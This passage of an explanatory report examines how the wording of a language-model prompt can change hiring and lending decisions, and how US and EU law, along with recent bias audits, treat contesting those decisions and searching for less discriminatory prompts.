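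The AI Act is the only other entry that applies to private companies, but these three articles impose duties on providers and do not entitle a rejected applicant to a new decision. If a private Canadian employer rejects an engineer who scored 58, when an equally good prompt would have given 62, the engineer would therefore need evidence about many other applicants. The two scores show that the engineer's own result depended on the prompt, but not that such results are more common in one group than in another.

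## What a person can contest

The engineer who scored 58 probably has no legal claim to a different decision, but may still have a right to learn why the application failed and to ask for another look. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge its grounds and have it changed. A rejected applicant can challenge four different things, and existing rights help mainly with the first two:

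| What the applicant challenges | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I have six years of Python experience, not two" | The applicant's employment records |
| The application of the criteria | "You ask for five years and I have six, but you marked it as missing" | Comparing the file with the criteria |
| The criteria | "Nobody needs five years of Python for this job" | Evidence about the job |
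| The choice of prompt | "An equally good prompt would have accepted me" | Running other prompts on the same file |

If the résumé was accurate, the engineer has no errors to correct, and rerunning the same prompt on it will produce roughly 58 again.

The second and fourth complaints can overlap. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as whether someone holds a licence, and two prompts give different answers, one of those answers is wrong. The applicant can then complain of a mistake without mentioning prompts. But if the criterion is "communicates well", two careful recruiters could read the same résumé and disagree. The applicant can't prove a mistake, so they can only complain about the prompt.

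### Two reasons for one refusal

Two prompts can also lead to the same decision with different stated reasons. Suppose a lender would refuse an applicant under either of two prompts. With prompt A, the model's output gives the reason that the applicant's income is too low for the loan. With prompt B, the output rates the income as sufficient but gives the reason that the applicant has not been in the job long enough. The reason in the refusal letter then depends on which prompt the lender used.

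Acting on that letter can hurt an applicant's chances. Someone who receives A's reason might move to a better-paid job, which resets their time in the job to zero, and that would count against them if the lender has since switched to B.

The reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. The lender can test this by raising the income in the file and running prompt A again. If the model still refuses the loan, low income was probably not the main reason. If it now approves, the reason holds for prompt A, but the lender still doesn't know whether it holds for prompt B.

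### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers work, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, with some exemptions, whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An organisation that uses such a system has to provide:

- notice that it uses the system, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
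- an explanation of an adverse decision within 30 days, covering the system's role and how to ask for its name, version, developer and the kinds of personal data it used;
- on request, instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data, though not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations";
- on request, human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The engineer learns from the notice only that a system exists. The version number in the explanation might help if it changed with every new prompt, but the Act doesn't require that. The right to correction doesn't help, because the 58 is a score.

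Human review is more promising. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. A reviewer who reads the résumé afresh could advance the engineer without finding out what the system would have decided with another prompt. That might satisfy the engineer, but the employer would learn nothing about its prompt.

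The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the Act takes effect. The office filed a draft in August 2026, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It appears not to have published a final version by early December, so the details may still change.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an organisation to state its principal reasons specifically. It could cite "credit score and length of employment", for example, but not just "internal standards". If a score was among the reasons, the organisation would have to give it to the person. On request, it would also have to hand over every input about that person. This probably wouldn't include the prompt, because a prompt is not information about the applicant.

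The score can still help an applicant decide whether to contest a decision. Disagreements between models tend to cluster near the cutoff, so an applicant who scores 58 against a pass mark of 60 has good reason to ask about other prompts, while an applicant who scores 20 does not. Businesses want to keep scores private. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The Chamber wants businesses to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, which would leave applicants unable to tell how close they were to the cutoff.

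The August draft's rules on human review have no obvious place for a complaint about the choice of prompt. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, including through errors in "configuration" or "instruction", the organisation may fix it and run it again. If the system considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer should look at further evidence. Neither situation applies to an engineer who was rejected under one good prompt but would have been accepted under another.

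One of the draft's examples would leave the engineer with no effective way to contest the decision. In it, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the person's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer can then confirm the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. A system with a defensible prompt will nearly always have "worked properly" in this sense. The example also fits poorly with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence.

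The October revision may have changed these provisions. Crenshaw still considers its rules on human review more prescriptive than the Act, while EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the draft rules leave organisations ways to avoid responsibility.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. According to Crenshaw, the office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. An engineer whose employer ignores a request for review may therefore be able to do little except complain to the state.

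Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's previous AI law, which the new Act replaces. HR Dive (2026) reports that a judge suspended enforcement of the earlier law at both sides' request, and that xAI was to file new papers after the state adopted rules or a replacement law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended, but the order concerned the old law, and no court appears to have suspended the new one. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in May that the case could delay the start date.

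### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer organisations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million. The rules also apply only when the system replaces human decision-making, so a business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

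People can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the output about them. "Parameters" could plausibly include the prompt. If so, an applicant with access to the same model could rerun the prompt and try small changes to it. The business would still not have to say which other prompts it had tested, or whether any of them gave a different answer.

A business must also let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Hiring and admissions decisions are exempt if the business uses the system solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The engineer's employer could probably rely on this exception, since a defensible prompt works about as well as any other. The engineer might therefore be able to see the prompt in California but not appeal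 the decision, while in Colorado they might be able to appeal without seeing the prompt.

### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required US lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender really considered, but the official commentary says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of employment" is sufficient.

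In the earlier example, the lender's letter could accurately cite income under prompt A or length of employment under prompt B. Either letter could comply with the rules, and the applicant wouldn't learn from it that the other was possible. The lender also wouldn't have to mention if a third prompt would have approved the loan. The applicant might argue that the choice of prompt was the real reason for the refusal, but the rules are about factors in the assessment, such as income, and the order of a list of criteria is hard to describe as such a factor.

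These rules don't entitle the applicant to an appeal or a human reviewer, but unlike Colorado's Act, they let applicants sue a lender that breaks them.

### Article 22 and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

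The article doesn't limit the grounds for contesting a decision, so a person can object to the prompt. But it doesn't specify what the reviewer must do about that objection, and a person can hardly raise it without knowing that another prompt would have given a different answer.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

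That kind of explanation describes how the outcome would differ if the person's data changed and the system stayed the same. Finding out whether the prompt mattered requires changing the prompt while keeping the data fixed. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval. It wouldn't have to add that reordering the criteria in its prompt would have done the same. The procedure "actually applied" arguably includes the prompt that was used, but not the alternatives.

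The ruling on trade secrets may be more useful here. A company that considers the information secret must still give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person should see. A court could examine a company's prompts in the same way without publishing them.

### An appeal with ten prompts

None of these rights would reliably reveal that a decision depended on the prompt, but an organisation could set up an appeal that would. Suppose a lender chooses a panel of ten defensible prompts before it accepts applications. One is the prompt it will use, and the other nine vary its wording, order and worked examples. The lender also decides to run each prompt five times per appeal and count the majority answer, which reduces the effect of chance. It leaves a dated copy of the prompts and procedure with an outside auditor.

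The lender refuses an applicant, who appeals without disputing any facts. The panel splits, with six prompts approving the loan and four refusing it.

This shows that the refusal depended on the choice of prompt, but not that the applicant should get the loan. If the ten prompts were a random sample from a much larger set of defensible ones, the share of that set that favours the applicant could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%.

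The vote is also weaker evidence about the applicant than it seems. Suppose each prompt is right 80% of the time, for good and bad borrowers alike. If their errors were independent, each approval would multiply the odds that the applicant is a good borrower by four, and each refusal would divide them by four. Six approvals and four refusals would multiply the odds by 16. But all ten prompts run on the same model and tend to produce the same errors, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

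The reviewer should therefore read the application, decide on its merits and explain the decision, because a six-to-four split in the model's answers gives little reason to decide either way. The narrow majority isn't enough to justify approving the loan. The reviewer also shouldn't uphold the refusal because the original prompt was defensible, since the prompts that led to approval are equally defensible.

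Ideally, the reviewer would read the file before seeing the vote, so that the numbers don't sway them. The reasons generated under each prompt can help afterwards. If all four refusals cite a gap in employment, and the file shows that the applicant was on parental leave, the reviewer can weigh that fact against the refusals.

If the reviewer still can't decide, the lender can approve the loan as long as the likely loss is acceptable.

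Other votes are easier to handle. If all ten prompts lead to a refusal, the complaint about the choice of prompt fails, although the applicant can still dispute the facts or the criteria. If nine lead to approval and only the prompt in use leads to a refusal, the reviewer should need a good reason to uphold the refusal. The lender should also find out why its prompt gave a different result, because other applicants may have had the same problem.

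The procedure favours people who appeal. Someone with the same six-to-four split who accepts the refusal gets nothing, unless the lender refers such cases to a person before deciding. Applicants approved with only four prompts in favour have no reason to complain, so appeals can only increase the number of approvals. If the lender doesn't allow for this, it will approve more loans than it intended.

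Colorado may also pose a legal obstacle. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules bar automated systems from assisting in human review. If the final rules keep this ban, the lender would probably have to run the panel separately to establish whether the prompt mattered, then have the reviewer decide without using the panel.

### Records that make a rerun possible

To rerun a decision, the organisation needs to have kept:

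- the full prompt, including any worked examples and documents that the system looked up;
- the applicant's file exactly as the model received it;
- the exact model version;
- the settings, such as the temperature, the number of runs and the cutoff;
- the model's complete output;
- the other prompts it tested, with their results and its reasons for choosing between them.

The Colorado General Assembly requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. Its examples include version identifiers and logs of changes, but not prompts. The August draft has a longer list for human reviews, which includes the reviewer's training, the evidence and a written justification, but it doesn't mention prompts either.

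Suppliers must also tell their customers about updates likely to materially affect a system's outputs, including changes to "default settings". This plausibly covers a new default prompt. An employer that writes a prompt only for its own use is not a developer under the Act, so it has no similar duty to announce a change.

Keeping the text is not enough if the supplier withdraws the model a year later. For applicants near the cutoff, the organisation could run the whole panel at the time of the decision and store the answers, so that they are still available if someone appeals after the model is withdrawn.

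Lenders and employers, like public agencies, have a reason not to test alternative prompts and record the results, because the record could show they knew that different prompts led to different decisions on the same case. Requiring every large lender to test a panel of prompts would remove the advantage a lender gains by not testing.

### Objections to the panel

Trade secrecy is the easiest objection to answer, because telling an applicant that six of ten prompts approved the loan reveals almost nothing about the prompts' wording. A company may want to keep that wording secret because it put effort into writing it, or because applicants who knew it could tailor their applications to it. If there is a dispute, a regulator or court can read the prompts in confidence.

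Running the prompts costs little. Ten prompts run five times each, at 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that suppliers charge for) per run, use 200,000 tokens, which cost $1 at $5 per million. Human time costs far more. Suppose an employer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants and a tenth of those rejected appeal. Reading the 990 files at half an hour each would take one person about 12 weeks. If the panel splits on 15% of them, only about 150 need a full reading because of the choice of prompt, although others may need one because of disputed facts.

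Proving that ten prompts are about equally good is also expensive, since it can take thousands of past cases with known outcomes. A small employer couldn't do this, but its software supplier could test one panel of prompts for all its customers. Under Colorado's August draft, whether review is commercially reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size, the cost of the review and the harm to the person. Review is presumed reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, but a missed first interview probably wouldn't qualify.

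Appeals could go on forever if each new prompt gave an applicant another chance. The obvious limit is to run the panel once per decision, and again only if the facts change or somebody made a mistake in the first run. An applicant who thinks the panel itself is badly chosen is objecting to a policy that affects every applicant, and a regulator is better placed to handle that than the reviewer of a single file.

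Applicants might also search for a favourable prompt on their own. Suppose only a tenth of defensible prompts would accept a weak candidate. If that candidate tries 20 defensible prompts at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one will accept them, so finding one that does is weak evidence. A panel fixed in advance avoids this problem because everyone faces the same ten prompts and the result is the share that accept, rather than a single success.

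The organisation can cheat in the same way by filling the panel with ten near-copies of its own prompt, which would almost always produce the same refusal as the original. Before the first application arrives, the auditor who holds the dated copy should therefore also check that the prompts really differ.

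## Searching for prompts that disadvantage protected groups less

An organisation with several equally accurate prompts may find that one of them rejects far more people from a particular ethnic group than the others do. It then has a reason to use one of the others instead, and under some US laws it may be liable if it doesn't.

Suppose the ten applicants from the earlier example belong to two ethnic groups. Applicants 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 are in group X, and applicants 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 are in group Y. As before, each of the four prompts advances five people and is 80% accurate.

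| Prompt | Advanced from group X | Advanced from group Y | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 6 (80%) | 1 (20%) | 0.25 |
| B | 2, 3, 6 (60%) | 1, 5 (40%) | 0.67 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 (60%) | 1, 7 (40%) | 0.67 |
| D | 2, 3 (40%) | 1, 5, 7 (60%) | 0.67, in favour of Y |

The adverse impact ratio is the selection rate of the less-selected group divided by that of the more-selected group. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. All four prompts have ratios below 0.8, but A's is by far the lowest, and the employer could switch from A to B without losing any accuracy.

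The ratio doesn't show who gains from a switch. B and C have the same ratio, but only B accepts applicant 5, the qualified member of group Y whom A rejects. Switching from A to B replaces applicant 4, a qualified member of group X, with applicant 5. Switching from A to C replaces applicant 6 with applicant 7, and neither is qualified.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate-impact claim in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs.

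Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe a claim as having three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a disadvantaged group.
2. The organisation shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

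A rejected member of group Y could first cite prompt A's ratio of 0.25. The employer would answer that A identifies capable engineers with 80% accuracy, and the claimant would then present prompt B.

Courts disagree about how well the alternative has to perform. Some have required it to be "equally effective", while the federal employment agency has suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. Courts have also rejected alternatives that cost a lot, but have not excused employers merely because a change would add some administrative expense. In employment cases, the statute also requires the employer to have refused to adopt the alternative, so an employer that switched to B as soon as it learned of B could argue that it never refused.

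Few rulings answer these questions. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) reports that courts have rarely reached the third step in lending cases, and that regulators' cases usually settle before anyone discusses it.

### The argument for a duty to search

The person who lost out usually has to find an alternative that disadvantages protected groups less. Black and colleagues argue that the organisation should have to look for one before it starts using a model, and prove at the second step of a claim that it did.

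One reason is that equally accurate models usually exist and tend to differ in how they treat groups. Unless a company happened to pick the model with the smallest disparity, one with a smaller disparity is probably available. The statutes allow a practice with a disparate impact only if it is necessary or meets a business need, and Black and colleagues think it makes little sense to call a model necessary when an equally accurate one does less harm. They also point out that companies are much better placed to search than rejected applicants are. A company has the data and already tries many versions of a model to find an accurate one, so comparing the versions' selection rates adds little work.

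The proposal has some basis in older law. A federal appeals court held in the 1970s that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative existed. Federal guidelines from 1978 likewise called for a reasonable search for alternatives when employers validated a test. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 placed the burden of showing an alternative on the claimant in employment cases. The duty to search is therefore mostly a proposal for how courts and regulators should read the law.

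The case of Upstart, a company that assesses loans with machine learning, illustrates both sides of the argument. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that it approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The process had taken most of two years, and Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

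Black and colleagues conclude that Upstart would have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply if it had searched from the start. That seems likely, but a duty to search would not have settled the dispute, which was about how much worse an alternative may be and still count as equally good. An employer choosing among prompts faces the same question when it sets the tolerance for its defensible set, which is another reason to do so before seeing any results.

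Critics also object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be slightly better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. The company sets a value on each point of reduced disparity and a cost for training one more model. It stops when it can show, with high probability, that the expected benefit of another model is below that cost. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several tests fewer than ten models were enough.

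In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described lenders building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

### What a search can find and prove

Gillis and colleagues treat the search as an exact mathematical problem. Their software searches all possible linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, for the one with the smallest gap between groups. The new model may not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay or approve a larger share of those who would default. The software either returns a better model or shows that no linear model can do better on those data. A lender can use the second result as evidence that it had no better linear alternative.

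The researchers tested the method on three public datasets, with two kinds of starting model and three sets of lending conditions. They minimised the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused, so a change like the one from A to C would not have counted as an improvement. In one test with credit data, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. That test compared people with short and long credit files, groups that US law does not protect but that lenders use as a stand-in for protected ones. The researchers then checked the new models on data kept out of the search, and the improvement persisted in 15 of 18 cases.

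The fresh data matter because a search can find a model that looks better only on the cases it was tested on. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show how this could go wrong in court. Suppose a claimant proposes a model that approves every past applicant known to have repaid and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A judge would reject such an obvious trick, but a complicated model can do much the same thing less visibly. By the time of a trial, both sides have seen all the data, so no fresh data are left to test the proposal.

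Laufer and colleagues therefore say that the test should be how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, which requires judgement as well as measurement. They also warn about hindsight, because even if two models looked equally fair before use, one will usually have a smaller disparity among the people who actually applied. A claimant could then present that model as the fairer alternative, although the company had no way to know this in advance. This is a form of what researchers call D-hacking, or picking whichever model looks least discriminatory on the data at hand.

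Companies sometimes defend a disparity by saying that accuracy requires it. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness, U, as the share of qualified people it accepts, minus λ times the share of unqualified people it accepts, where λ sets how much the second kind of mistake matters. If group 1 has the larger share of qualified people, an equally useful model with no disparity is mathematically possible as long as U is no higher than

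U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (q₁ − q₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and q₁ and q₂ are the qualified shares of each group. In the ten-applicant example, 60% of group X and 40% of group Y are qualified. With λ at 1, U* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Each of the four prompts accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified ones, so its U is 0.6. The employer therefore can't say that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. For example, advancing applicants 1, 2, 3 and 5 would take two people from each group and make only one mistake. However, this shortlist would leave one of the five places empty, and there may be no prompt that produces it.

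Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the model with the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues show that this is also a weak excuse, because a company with full information about the population could quickly get as close to the minimum as it liked. With ordinary data, the results are more modest. In one experiment, they trained up to 100 models, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people and tested it on another. On a large income dataset, this reduced one type of model's disparity by about 1 percentage point and slightly improved its usefulness. Another type's disparity fell by 1.7 points, but it became less useful. On a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, they found no reliable improvement.

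The chosen model was also often not the best. For the type that improved by about 1 point, it had the smallest disparity on the new people only 37% of the time. So a company that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Black and colleagues would let a claimant use such a model as evidence that the company knew of an alternative. Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing companies for rejecting such models. They seem right if the rejected model looked no better at the time, because punishment would make it safest for companies never to search.

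### Searching by editing text

Trying another prompt costs far less than training another model. Under the same assumptions as for the appeal panel, running 20 prompts on 500 past applications costs about $200, which is a small expense for an employer that spends thousands of dollars on recruiting. But the employer also has to collect or estimate applicants' group membership and keep that information secure.

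Claimants can also search more easily. To challenge a prompt, they need the original prompt, a set of applications where each applicant's group is known, and access to the same language model, whereas challenging a trained model may require the training data and a team of specialists. A court can order the employer to hand over the prompt and the applications. This weakens the argument that only the organisation can realistically search, but it still makes more sense for the employer to spend $200 on a search before rejecting anyone than for a rejected applicant to spend it two years later.

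The exact search of Gillis and colleagues works only for linear models, not for written instructions, so an employer that tries 50 prompts and finds nothing better can't prove that no better prompt exists. The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues is hard to apply to prompts that people edit by hand. It assumes that each new candidate comes from the same random procedure, but a person who edits a prompt usually learns from the previous attempt. An employer could get closer to that assumption by having a language model generate random rewordings of one fixed instruction.

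The most useful edits may be those that change a criterion. A requirement of "ten years of continuous experience" excludes many people who took time off to raise children, most of whom are women. Deleting "continuous" may narrow the gap much more than repeatedly rewording an instruction such as "You are an impartial hiring assistant". It also changes the hiring policy, so the employer has to ask whether the job requires unbroken experience. Before machine learning, a claimant might have proposed a similar change as a less discriminatory alternative, such as a different test or a lower height requirement. A claimant who proposes such an edit can also explain why it should work for future applicants, which is difficult with a prompt that happened to score well.

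### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Suppose an employer tests 20 prompts on 200 people from each group, and each prompt selects about 30% of them. The measured gap in selection rates has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

Suppose that all 20 prompts have the same true gap and that their errors are independent. The employer picks the one with the smallest measured gap. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors better than the mean, so the chosen prompt will look about 8.6 points better than it is. If the true gap is 10 points, the employer will typically see a gap of less than 2 points and conclude that it has solved the problem. With the next group of applicants, the gap will again be around 10 points.

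Results from real prompts are correlated, because the employer runs all the prompts on the same people through the same model, and most of those people get the same decision from every prompt. If the sample contains unusually strong members of group Y, every prompt will show a smaller gap. Only applicants who get different decisions from different prompts can make one prompt look better than another. If each pair of the 20 prompts gives different decisions for 10% of the people in each group, the exaggeration falls from 8.6 points to about 4.2, which is still enough to make a gap of 10 points look like one of about 6.

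To correct this, the employer has to test the chosen prompt on applicants whose results weren't used to choose it, since it chose the prompt for doing well on the original ones. The test also has to be fairly large, because measuring one prompt's gap to within 3 points either way takes about 1,800 people per group at these selection rates. Measuring the difference between the old prompt's gap and the new one's takes only about 850 per group if the two prompts disagree on 10% of people.

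Fresh data on selection rates are easier to get than fresh data on accuracy. The employer can run both prompts on next month's applicants and compare the gaps between groups without waiting to see who does the job well. The employer still needs known outcomes, or constructed résumés with known qualifications, to check that the new prompt is as accurate as the old one.

### What recent audits found

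Most audits of language models change a name or another sign of group membership and leave the rest of the file alone, to test whether the model treats otherwise identical people differently. An employer also needs to know the adverse impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates across all applicants. A prompt can have a poor ratio even if the model ignores names completely. For example, a prompt that marks down career breaks will probably reject women at a higher rate, whatever names are on the résumés.

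Early results suggested that a sentence in the prompt could remove most of the bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of hypothetical decision. The model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, greatly reduced these differences.

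Such instructions were much less successful in a mortgage audit by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each application, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share to those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level. Four small open models then decided both versions under a plain prompt and three variants, which added an instruction to comply with fair-lending law, an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, or the role of a fair-lending examiner.

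With the plain prompt, three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates for those three models, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Cast as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
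| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

One instruction halved the gap for one model but slightly widened it for another. Telling Qwen to comply with fair-lending law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. An employer or lender therefore can't assume that a prompt that reduced bias will still do so after the model is updated.

The anti-bias instructions also affected the reasons for refusal. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, including "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. With the plain prompt, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. With the instruction to comply with fair-lending law, they did so in 35. A lender that looked only at refusal rates would miss this. Mistral 7B, for instance, refused the two versions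 at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons for refusing the minority version. Under every anti-bias prompt, Llama 3.1 also began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

These results may not carry over to the systems that lenders use. The models are small, and the applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also didn't use the chat format that each model was trained on, and omitting it can weaken the effect of instructions. Because they had no repayment records, they couldn't tell whether the four prompts were equally accurate. On this evidence, therefore, none of them qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative.

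A lender could delete those two facts from the file, which is simpler than telling a model to ignore the neighbourhood and would make the paired applications identical. But this only works for information that is easy to separate from the rest. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave language models résumés that had no names, listed the same declared language, and differed only in a section on community work and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time on average, though much less often when the clues were subtle.

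The same experiment shows how a question's format can create an apparent bias. When the models had to choose between two résumés and could not declare a tie, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between minority and Anglo applicants, far below four-fifths. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared. Much of the disparity had come from a preference for whichever résumé was listed first, and for résumés with the extra section filled in. An employer could mistake the prompt that allows ties for a less discriminatory one. But an employer with one interview slot and two tied candidates still has to pick one, and the outcome for each group depends on how it breaks the tie.

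Vohra and Ravikiran tested an earlier finding that models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking them side by side. They used ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one for hiring, but not for lending or triage. The effect of being listed first was about as large as any difference between groups, and possibly larger.

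Their test of rewordings, mentioned earlier, shows how differences between applications can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. At first, a rewording seemed to turn the models against Black-sounding names, with a raw difference of −0.32. But the Black-sounding and white-sounding names had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. An employer that tests one prompt on January's applicants and another on February's could make the same mistake.

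Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a different mistake that they made in an early draft. They found that the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on the same group, and took this as evidence of bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance alone would have produced nearly all of the apparent bias. An employer that compares many ethnic groups should measure their spread against that of the same number of repeated runs.

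The corrected study covered four models and five prompts. Three prompts asked for a direct decision, step-by-step reasoning, or an imagined debate between two reviewers, and a fourth let the model request more information. The fifth was as long as the step-by-step prompt but did not ask for reasoning, so the researchers could check whether length alone explained any difference. In hiring, four combinations of model and prompt showed a small difference between groups, and names that suggested white men scored lowest in all four. So an employer can't assume it knows which group its prompt disadvantages. Morla and colleagues also cite research in which anti-bias instructions worked in simple tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

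### When a fairer prompt might itself discriminate

An instruction to give members of group Y ten extra points would be disparate treatment. Federal employment law also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, so an employer can't correct the disparity from prompt A by setting a lower passing score for one group.

An instruction not to consider race mentions race but asks for equal treatment, so it is much easier to defend. The mortgage audit suggests that in practice it may not work, or may make matters worse. An employer would have trouble explaining why it kept such an instruction after finding in tests that it widened the gap.

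In the hardest case, the prompt never mentions race, but the employer chose it because of its results for each group. Suppose the employer switches from prompt A to prompt B for this reason. Applicant 4 is qualified, belongs to group X and would have advanced under A. Has the employer rejected applicant 4 because of race?

Black and colleagues say no, because B applies the same instructions to everybody and nobody's race affects the assessment of their file. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions concerned the use of race in decisions about individual applicants, and rested on a part of the Constitution that does not directly bind private companies. On this view, comparing the effects of two prompts is more like choosing where to advertise a job so that more people see it.

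Applicant 4 could reply that the employer wanted fewer people from group X to advance and chose the prompt that achieved this. The best precedent for that reply is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

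Timing therefore matters a great deal. An employer that compares prompts on past applications and picks B before opening the vacancy is designing a test. If it instead runs A on the current applicants, dislikes the result and switches to B, its position is much closer to New Haven's.

The employer's stated aim also matters. A rule of choosing the accurate prompt with the smallest gap, whichever group is behind, treats the groups alike. An employer that chose D over B because it wanted group Y to come out ahead could not defend its choice by saying it treated the groups alike. In the example, B and D have the same ratio, so the employer would need a reason other than the size of the gap to choose between them.

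### The law at the end of 2026

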